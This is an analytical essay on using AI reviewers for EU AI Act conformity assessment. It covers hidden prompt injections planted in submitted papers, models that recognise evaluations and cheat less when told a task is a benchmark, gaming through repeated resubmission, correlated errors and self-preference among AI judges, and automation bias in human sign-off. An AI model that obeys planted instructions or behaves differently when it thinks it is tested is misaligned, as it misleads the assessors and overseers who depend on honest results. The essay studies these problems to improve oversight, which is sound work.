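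One author defended the instructions as a way to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin finds this hard to believe, since someone setting a real trap would ask the AI for something odd rather than a good review. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

The effect of planted text depends on the model and on what the reviewer asks it to do. Lin cites an experiment in which planted text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own tests, hidden instructions changed nothing when Lin explicitly asked the model for criticism.

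Conferences responded quickly to hidden instructions. ICML, another machine-learning conference, declared them scientific misconduct in 2025, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to use AI. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers compare the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. ICLR treats a hidden instruction as attempted collusion and, if it produces a favourable review, holds both the author and the reviewer responsible. APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) quotes an author whose paper a conference rejected for misconduct, although its rules did not yet explicitly ban hidden instructions.

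Conference organisers have also used the technique. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of ICML 2026 put hidden marks in every submitted paper to identify reviews written by AI. They caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but had used it in a total of 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of all reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers as a result.

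The more important result for an assessment body is that most of the leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80 per cent of the time in a trial the organisers ran shortly before the submission deadline. These instructions were harmless, and models might be less likely to follow an instruction to approve an applicant. Still, a notified body that gives an applicant's documents to a commercial model can't assume that the model will ignore instructions in them.

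### Can AI models recognise a test?

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test. A product built on a language model may recognise a test without being programmed to, because the model has learned what tests look like. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge which of 746 records of conversations and computer tasks came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so these scores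 are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal calculations also differ between tests and real use in all six models it examined.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers compared six models in a safety test with the same models in similar real situations, taken from anonymised logs of the company's programming assistant. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test runs, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases.

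The models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test measured whether a model respects warnings. When a model guessed this correctly, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it guessed that the aim was the opposite, to resist malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time. The researchers caution that the test runs only roughly match the real cases. If the result holds more widely, recognising a test can lead to false refusals as well as false approvals.

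Other recent figures suggest that some models behave better when they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, on two Anthropic models given a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57 to 53 per cent.

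In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43 per cent of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal state that it had taken the situation for a test and that this had influenced a choice. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the audits made the model look better or worse than it is.

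Some studies find less cause for concern. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one in which models that said they were under test behaved much as they otherwise would. But it also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. An assessment body could likewise be unable to tell whether its test results are reliable.

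A simple program that ranks CVs is unlikely to learn by itself to treat an assessor's test applications differently from real ones, although its provider could build this in. A CV tool that runs on a language model might do so without the provider knowing, and threatening the provider with penalties would then do little good.

### Twenty attempts at 5 per cent

Suppose an AI reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of passing a defective CV tool, and the provider may resubmit as often as it likes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

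1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A reviewer that catches the defect 19 times out of 20 would therefore still have a 64 per cent chance of eventually approving the tool.

Real attempts aren't independent, because the same model reviews much the same file each time. If it overlooks a defect for a reason that doesn't change between attempts, such as an ambiguous table, it will overlook that defect every time. In the extreme case, one defective file in 20 always gets through and the other 19 never do, so resubmitting the same file achieves nothing. When authors in the NeurIPS experiment resubmitted without changing a checklist answer or its justification, Goldberg and colleagues found that the verdict was the same 81 per cent of the time, better 7 per cent and worse 12 per cent. Changes to the paper itself may explain some of those differences. Applicants can therefore sometimes get a better verdict by chance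 if they resubmit, but this helps them less than the formula implies.

An applicant who reads each refusal and adjusts the file, however, has a better chance of approval at the next attempt. The table compares four invented cases. In each, the average chance of approval at the first attempt is 5 per cent.

| Assumption about defective files | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 20 attempts |
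|---|---|---|---|
| One in 20 always passes, the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Half never pass, half have a 10% chance each time | 5% | 14% | 44% |
| All have an independent 5% chance each time | 5% | 14% | 64% |
| The chance rises by one percentage point with each attempt | 5% | 17% | 96% |

Validation that tests each file once can't distinguish between these cases. An assessment body would have to resubmit some defective files several times, both unchanged and after someone has tried to improve the wording, and count how many eventually pass. In the earlier example with 200 failing systems, three independent attempts each would raise false approvals from 20 to 54.

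Making the reviewer give the same answer to the same file every time removes luck from the result, but it also lets anyone with a copy of the reviewer predict that result exactly. An applicant with a copy can test files in private and submit only once, with a file it knows will pass. The provider of the CV tool doesn't need to do this, because it assesses itself. It can choose the AI reviewer, run it until the verdict is favourable and keep only the last report.

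### What each defence costs

An assessment body can easily screen files for hidden text by comparing the text a person sees on the page with the text the software extracts, and treating any difference as suspicious. This check can't detect polishing, which involves no hidden text. Wang and colleagues also describe a detection method that recognised many hidden instructions but became less effective once the attacker could adapt to it.

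Checking evidence at its source is the most direct way to catch invented evidence. For the CV tool, an assessor could ask for the raw results of the bias test or run the test again. In one study that Wang and colleagues cite, auditors of research papers were right 55 per cent of the time with the paper alone and 82 per cent when they also had the code, the logs and the records of each run.

Checking applicants' evidence takes staff time and access to data. When ICLR (2026) looked for invented references, at least three people examined each suspicious paper before the conference rejected it, and authors could still appeal. Anyone can look up a reference, but checking a bias test requires access to confidential data. The AI Act gives notified bodies access to a provider's training and test data where they need it and lets them run their own tests, but neither applies under internal control.

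Limiting the number of attempts reduces the role of luck. The AI Act already requires an applicant to declare in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body. A notified body could also charge for each attempt or impose a waiting period. Much of this burden falls on honest applicants, particularly a small company that misunderstood a criterion and needs a second try. Vaguer feedback also burdens them, since it makes a real fault harder to repair as well as harder to hide. It may be better to keep earlier findings open. If the first review found that the bias test left out people over 55, the second reviewer would start from that finding and check what the provider has changed in the tool or the test, so a lucky second verdict couldn't erase it.

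Keeping test cases secret makes it harder for applicants to design a product just to pass them. Volkswagen could prepare its cars because it knew the driving programme in advance. But somebody has to keep writing new cases, and different applicants may get cases that aren't equally hard. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models can also look artificial to the next, according to OpenAI findings reported by Infobae. Even simulations based on real conversations can contain small inconsistencies that reveal they are tests.

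Inspections after sale avoid this problem by examining real use, as the road tests did with Volkswagen. An inspector could compare the CV tool's scores for real applicants with its scores in the assessment. This comparison requires logs full of personal data, and it happens only after the tool has rejected people, a delay that may be unacceptable for a product like an insulin pump.

Penalties for false statements place little burden on anyone when applicants are honest, but they deter only companies that expect somebody to check. Under the AI Act, a company that gives a notified body or an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The body imposing a penalty must also be sure of the facts, and automated detection is often too unreliable to establish them. In 2026, NeurIPS tested 969 papers with software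 that detects AI-written text. The software gave its highest score to 28.2 per cent of them when it scored each paper as a whole, but to only 12.7 per cent when it scored short passages. ICML's hidden marks were much more reliable. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one wrongly flagged review at 1 in 10,000, and a person still checked each case.

### How much of the test may stay secret?

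Several of these defences work better if applicants know little about them, but secrecy can hurt innocent people. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), NeurIPS 2026 also put hidden marks into papers to catch reviewers who used AI. One reviewer found the marks, assumed the authors had planted them and at first rejected the paper. When reviewers asked about the marks, the organisers told them not to penalise individual papers, but refused to discuss the marks in detail because that would make them less effective.

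Applicants have a stronger case for being told the criteria than reviewers have for being told about a trap. A company can't design a product to meet a requirement it hasn't been told about, or contest a refusal without knowing which standard it failed. But an applicant that knows every detail of the test can prepare for it and ignore the requirement.

School exam boards deal with this by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret. For the CV tool, the assessment body would publish which groups it compares, how it measures fairness and how large a gap it tolerates, but not the test applications it will submit. Volkswagen needed to know the emission limit and the conditions under which it applied, but not the exact driving programme.

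The instructions to an AI reviewer seem to be part of the test, but they are also part of the standard, because a single word such as "harsh" can change the verdict. An assessment body that keeps them secret is therefore hiding some of its criteria. Secrecy also helps less than the body might expect, because applicants can practise on other models. There is a good case for publishing the instructions and relying on source checks and fresh test cases, even though publication makes rehearsal easier. ICML's experience offers some support for this. It caught hundreds of people with a method that was public for almost the whole review period, though probably only the careless ones.

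Test cases can't stay secret forever. A refused applicant needs to see the cases its product failed, or it can't tell whether the product is faulty or the refusal was a mistake. Once the applicant has seen those cases, the assessment body has to retire them and write new ones.

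## What changes when the reviewer shares the flaws of the system it reviews?

An AI reviewer can overlook a fault it shares with the system it reviews, even if the provider doesn't try to game the review. Suppose the CV tool runs on a language model that has learned to treat a career break as a sign of a weaker candidate, and the provider's documentation lists "gaps in recent experience" as something the tool marks down. A reviewer built on the same or a similar model may accept this as sensible because it has learned the same association.

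The insulin pump is less exposed to this problem because its software, which calculates doses from glucose readings, has little in common with a language model. But the notified body might use one AI reviewer to check another, and both could overlook the same gap in the pump's documentation. Reviewers have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong on the same cases.

### Why do different models make the same mistakes?

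Companies train their large models on much of the same public text and use similar methods to make them follow instructions. Some also train new models on text generated by older ones, which can pass on the older models' mistakes. If public text contains little about how hiring tests can disadvantage people returning from a long illness, every model trained on it may have the same gap, whichever company built it.

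Multiple-choice tests make shared mistakes easy to count. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Shared training probably doesn't explain all of this agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

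Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no connection between the two, so an assessment body can't assume that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

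*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy even after Goel and colleagues corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They don't claim to know why, and they note that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

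They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model got 51 per cent right on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model only 41 per cent. A judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, and an AI reviewer could pass the CV tool's treatment of career breaks for the same reason.

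The pattern also holds for newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same cases. Five small open models, which anyone can download, were less accurate, at 66 per cent, but their errors were also less correlated, at 0.20.

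Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task closer to checking documents. Nine models from seven families classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas nine judges making independent errors would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

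These studies convert the average correlation into an effective number of reviewers:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

By this measure, Kohli's nine models, with an average correlation of 0.39, are equivalent to 2.2 independent models, and the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested are equivalent to 1.4. The measure indicates how much independent evidence a panel provides, but it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. Kohli's panel scored 72.0 per cent, hardly better than its best member's 71.8. But *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling product data for online shops, reports that a panel of 21 AI judges beat each of its members, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

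### What does a second reviewer add?

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10 per cent of failing systems, and the assessment body passes a file only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, both miss the same system 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. If the misses are correlated, the formula is:

chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two reviewers each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a failing system, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. The chance that both miss it is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5 per cent.

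In the earlier example, where 200 of 1,000 systems fail, one reviewer lets 20 of those 200 through. An independent second reviewer would catch 18 of the 20, but one whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's would catch only nine. The table applies the formula to some of the measured correlations.

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation | Both miss | False approvals among 200 failing systems |
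|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% | 2 |
| Average pair among Kohli's nine models | 0.39 | 4.5% | 9 |
| Worked example | 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 |
| Average pair among the three leading models of Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 6.0% | 12 |
| Identical verdicts on every file | 1 | 10.0% | 20 |

The measured correlations come from general tasks and cover both false positives and false negatives. Nobody appears to have measured how often two AI reviewers miss the same fault in an AI Act file.

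### Do models overrate their own output?

Providers can now use a language model to write their technical documentation, so an AI reviewer may be judging text written by the same model it runs on. Many models overrate text they wrote themselves, a tendency called self-preference.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports the experiment most like a compliance check. Twelve models wrote code and then judged, test by test, whether their own and one another's code would pass. Running the code showed which judgements were correct. When code failed a test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own code 1.8 times as often as unrelated models' code, and GPT-5 did so 20 times as often. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it wrongly passed at most 5 per cent of the failures in unrelated models' code. One large Qwen model showed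 no self-preference.

Self-preference was smaller when models judged whether a text followed simple instructions, such as using no commas, and was statistically clear for only two of the twelve models. In medical conversations, which the models judged partly on subjective criteria, GPT-5 overrated itself by about four points out of 100 compared with a panel of models. The effect was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy. If the same holds for assessments under the AI Act, self-preference would distort verdicts on whether oversight is effective more than verdicts on whether a log exists.

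AI judges may favour text from their own model family partly because its wording is familiar. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models, with no model judging its own text. Text from each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges, and differences in human-rated quality didn't explain this. The judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, word by word, and controlling for this predictability reduced the effect by 61 per cent. Pombal and colleagues found a weaker link with predictability, so this explanation remains uncertain.

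The results also vary with the task and the model. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle customer complaints, all four judges favoured their own model family, but GPT-5 did so least, the opposite of its result on code. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that the small model Llama 3 8B underrated its own text. Written criteria don't reliably prevent self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which analyses 13,760 judgements of medical answers by eight models, it persisted with and without a grading rubric.

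### Does this carry over to compliance?

For the CV tool, self-preference could be the fault that a reviewer needs to find. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models screening CVs preferred those they had written to equivalent ones written by people, and that larger models had a stronger preference. A tool with this flaw would disadvantage applicants who write their own CVs. If an AI reviewer based on the same model wrote all the test applications, they would all be in the style that the tool favours, and the test would not reveal the problem.

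There is much less evidence on documentation. An OpenAI model wrote all the extracts that Marino and colleagues used, so if OpenAI models strongly favoured their own family's writing, the others should have scored these extracts too high. GPT-4o and o3 mini did, but GPT-5 and o3 more often scored them too low. Without extracts by another company's model for comparison, these results can't show whether the models favoured their own family.

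In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) had four small models judge whether chatbot answers met criteria such as transparency and data privacy. In the most extreme disagreement, one model gave its own answer the lowest possible score and another gave that same answer the highest. This is a single case, and the models matched the reference answers only 51.5 to 69.1 per cent of the time. Self-preference probably affects some compliance verdicts, but nobody appears to have measured by how much. An assessment body could measure this by having two models write up the same facts and checking whether its AI reviewer's verdict depends on which model wrote them up.

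### When the applicant's supplier also supplies the reviewer

The AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of other operators with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. The body's managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems. These rules concern the body and its staff, and it is unclear how they apply to an AI model the body rents.

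Suppose a company sells a face-recognition system that runs on an OpenAI model, and the notified body's AI reviewer runs on one too. OpenAI then earns money whenever customers use the product and also supplies the model that reviews it. If the body switches to a Google model, a competitor of OpenAI supplies the reviewing model and may process confidential documents about a product built on OpenAI's technology. An unconnected supplier may be hard to find, since Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI.

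None of the studies above shows a supplier deliberately tuning a model to favour its customers, but self-preference could have the same effect unintentionally. This bias is harder to detect than a human assessor's conflict of interest. A notified body can ask its assessors about their shareholdings and previous employers, but someone has to compare many verdicts to detect a model's bias, and the supplier may replace the model before then.

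At a minimum, the body could record which models the reviewer and the product run on, and use a different reviewer when both models come from the same supplier. These steps would not bind the provider of the CV tool, which may use the same model to run the tool and to review it.

### One blind spot across the market

Nobody appears to have published figures on which AI models assessment bodies use. These bodies would have good reasons to choose the same few, since they all want the most accurate models and may buy software from the same vendors.

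Suppose 20 manufacturers each submit a pump to a different notified body, and all 20 pumps have an alarm that a child can switch off by accident. If human assessors independently miss this fault 10 per cent of the time, about two of the pumps get through. The 18 refusals make the fault widely known, and the authorities can re-examine the two approved pumps. Now suppose all 20 bodies use the same AI reviewer, which always misses one type of fault in ten and always catches the rest. The average number of false approvals is the same, but the reviewer either stops all 20 pumps or passes them all. If it passes them, there are no refusals to reveal the fault, and it may be discovered only when children are harmed.

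Using a variety of models would help less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each rank applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If all the employers used the same model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. If they ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent would get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so the simulation doesn't show how many were rejected in error.

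Human assessors share blind spots too, because they attend the same courses and read the same guidance. Kohli estimates that panels of people provide the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice the AI panel's 2.2 to 2.5. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli took the majority view of the 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct.

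A shared model's mistakes are also easier to correct. Once someone discovers the faulty alarm, the vendor can correct the AI reviewer for every notified body at once, and the bodies can search their old files for the same fault. Retraining hundreds of assessors would take much longer.

### Do mixed panels, different training or human checks help?

Using models from several families is the most popular remedy for shared flaws, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different families. Hossain and colleagues found practically no difference between pairs of leading models from different companies and pairs of Google models. Mixing families does more to reduce self-preference.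 In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a panel of models from five families reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation much more. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, but the small models were wrong 34 per cent of the time. Suppose such a model becomes the second reviewer in the worked example, missing 34 per cent of failing systems and wrongly flagging 34 per cent of compliant ones. It would cut false approvals from 20 to about nine, compared with 12 for a second leading model, but it would wrongly flag 272 of the 800 compliant systems. Tossing a coin for each system would cut false approvals to ten but would wrongly flag 400 compliant systems. Low correlation therefore helps little unless the second reviewer can also tell compliant systems from failing ones.

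When a panel of AI models decides by majority vote, a group of similar models can outvote the rest. Hossain and colleagues examined 319 cases in which a panel of ten small models had reached the wrong verdict. In 104 of them, removing one group of models with correlated errors would have reversed the verdict. But the researchers needed cases with known answers to identify that group.

Training reviewers on different data sounds more promising, but nobody seems to have tested it properly. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra training and the correlation fell by only 0.02, but the training was very brief and of the same kind for all three. Dussert instead assigned each criterion to the model that had judged it best, which raised agreement with the reference answers from 69.1 to 72.6 per cent. Dussert used the same 49 cases to choose and test the models, so the improvement is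 probably overstated.

Changing the review method may help more than using a different model as the reviewer. If a simple program tests a hiring system by submitting matched pairs of CVs, with and without a career break, the result doesn't depend on what a reviewing model has learned about such breaks, although somebody still has to think of running that test.

The remaining option is to have people check some of the verdicts. Dussert's system sends a case to a person when the AI judges disagree and treats their agreement as reliable. In Kohli's data, this would have caught most mistakes, but people would have had to check two-thirds of the cases. The nine models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 pairs, and the majority was wrong on about 251 of these. All nine agreed on the other 319, and the 29 mistakes among those would have gone unnoticed.

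Two similar reviewers agree on more of their mistakes. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on 18 failing systems and both approve 11. If each also wrongly flags 15 per cent of compliant systems, with the same correlation, about 640 files pass both reviewers. A person checking these at random would read about 58, on average, to find one false approval.

It would make more sense to choose files on which the AI reviewers agree but a shared mistake is likely or would be especially harmful. These include files that a reviewer's own model helped to write, and files that easily pass criteria human assessors often dispute, such as effective oversight. For the insulin pump, a notified body could reasonably have someone check every safety-critical finding, even when both AI reviewers agree.

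## Do human sign-off and appeal correct the AI's errors?

A person who checks an AI reviewer's findings improves them only by disagreeing when the AI is wrong. The British and German accreditation bodies rely on this when they require a person to decide every case. Nobody appears to have tested how well people check an AI's verdicts on AI Act files. Researchers have tested doctors, military cadets and paid online workers on other tasks, and the results range from alarming to fairly reassuring.

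### How people check a machine's output

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission), or they act on advice that is wrong (an error of commission). For example, if the AI reviewer's report on the insulin pump doesn't mention that nobody tested the alarm with children, an assessor who might have asked about children when working alone may not think of it when the report looks complete. This error of omission can let a dangerous pump through. An assessor makes an error of commission if the AI reviewer wrongly reports that a test is missing and the assessor refuses the pump without opening the appendix that contains the test.

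The experiment most like checking a file is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in companies' emissions reports. The researchers had planted the errors. The workers caught 82 per cent of misspelt numbers, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of figures that didn't fit the definitions printed at the bottom of every screen.

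An assessor may likewise notice that an AI reviewer has miscopied a number but accept its misreading of what counts as representative data. But every worker saw the AI's suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much of the trouble came from the AI rather than from difficult rules.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested the oversight recruiters are supposed to provide. They gave 528 people a job description and five CVs at a time, and asked them to pick three candidates within four minutes. With no AI, or with an unbiased one, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, people favoured that group too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Previous experience with hiring or AI made no difference.

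The candidates were about equally qualified, so following the advice didn't mean choosing someone visibly worse. People might resist more when it does. Still, the provider of the CV tool can't show that oversight is effective just by saying that a recruiter makes the final choice. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop aren't enough to solve the problem.

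Training and expertise don't remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors scored 84.9 per cent for their reasoning when the advice was sound, but 73.3 per cent when the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the six cases. The score is an average over all six cases, so the drop on the three with flawed advice was presumably larger.

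The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing ratings from a supposed AI. The AI rated the first ten mammograms correctly to win the radiologists' trust, then rated 12 of the next 40 wrongly. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's rating was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

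Other studies are more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check properly. Beck and colleagues found that offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers didn't improve accuracy, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because the bonus was just 75 pence.

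*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. A classification program could barely distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from other doctors' notes. So the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but this doesn't show they would have caught a serious error in one.

Assessors at a notified body are experts doing their own job, so the lower estimates may apply better to them. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that people defer more to an AI when its output is hard to verify. An AI's finding that a test is missing is hard to verify when the assessor would have to search 400 documents to confirm it.

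### What makes people more willing to disagree?

In one trial, doctors did better when they saw information about the AI's accuracy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had 72 doctors assess six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice again contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average accuracy rating that three models from different families gave the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

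An assessment body could copy this, but it shouldn't expect the same improvement. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the three models weren't especially likely to make the same ones. In real use the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own, and models from other families often make them too. When they do, the light would be green despite the error.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. When an AI reviewer quotes the passage behind each finding, the assessor can easily check that finding, but the quotes don't help the assessor notice problems the reviewer missed.

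The work involved in disagreeing also matters. In the emissions experiment, half the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they marked fewer as wrong than the other workers did. They accepted more real errors but also challenged fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. For an assessment body these effects don't cancel out, because accepting a false "requirement met" can put a dangerous pump on sale. A body that requires a written justification only when an assessor overrules the AI reviewer discourages disagreement it needs. It could instead ask assessors for a sentence of reasons whether they agree or disagree with the AI.

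Choosing the right people may also help. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. In the CV experiment, people who took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates were 13 per cent more likely to select those who didn't fit the stereotypes. That test addresses only one kind of bias and wouldn't help an assessor reading a pump's risk analysis.

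### Can a human signature make things worse?

Green (2021) argues that requiring people to oversee algorithms used by governments can do harm. The policies he examined expect people to notice an algorithm's mistakes and override only those, which he argues people mostly can't do. The requirement still reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a tool that it could not otherwise have justified. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to be in control.

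Suppose a notified body has an AI reviewer that misses one failing pump in ten. The body wouldn't be allowed to let the AI decide alone, but it may use it if an assessor signs each certificate. If the assessor has time only to skim the findings, nearly the same pumps reach patients as if the AI had decided alone, and the assessor can now be blamed. Part of Green's argument is that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, as he told the Financial Times in comments summarised in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Assessors at notified bodies will face the same pressure, because those bodies have new deadlines and hardly any more staff.

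One reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. Wilson and colleagues, whose own results support Green, list other reasons for keeping a person in the decision, including flexibility in different social contexts, accountability, and explanations that others can challenge. An assessor who misses some of the AI reviewer's mistakes can still explain a refusal to the manufacturer and change that decision.

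An imperfect human check is better than none if the alternative is an AI reviewer working alone. In the 1,000-submission example, an assessor who reads every file and catches half the AI reviewer's false approvals keeps ten defective systems off the market. But Green worries that human sign-off makes it acceptable to replace a more careful process. Accredited bodies are not allowed to delegate decisions to an AI, so their realistic alternative is an assessment done by people, and signing off on an AI's review compares less favorably with that.

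Green would keep human oversight but require an agency first to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A notified body could adopt the evidence requirement without requiring public approval, by measuring how often its assessors accept wrong findings.

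Current guidance is less demanding. In a June 2025 bulletin, UKAS tells assessment bodies to manage the risk of over-reliance on AI, and suggests audits, training and keeping a human in the loop. The last suggestion is odd, because the risk is that this human will stop checking the AI's work.

### Which files should a person read, and when?

In the 1,000-submission example, assessors who read only the 300 flagged files can clear the 120 compliant systems among them, but they miss all 20 false approvals among the 700 passed files.

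Human sign-off and appeal may even add errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which members of the public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. If assessors wrongly cleared 5 per cent of the 180 systems that the AI reviewer had rightly flagged, false approvals would rise from 20 to 29.

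Reading a random sample of the passed files at least gives assessors a chance of finding the missing ones. If they re-review 10 per cent, or 70 files, without error, they will find two of the 20 on average, and about one time in eight they will find none. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, they would need to read nearly 100 files.

The sample is more useful as a measurement. Two failures in 70 files suggest about 20 in all 700, though the true number could plausibly range from three to more than 60. Even so, the body learns of a problem that it could not have found from the flagged files.

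Assessors who know that the pile contains only files the AI reviewer passed know its verdict on each one. If they then caught false approvals only as often as the online workers caught errors involving definitions, they would find an average of 0.6 false approvals in the sample instead of two. The body could mix in some flagged files and hide the verdicts, so that assessors can't tell which files the AI reviewer passed.

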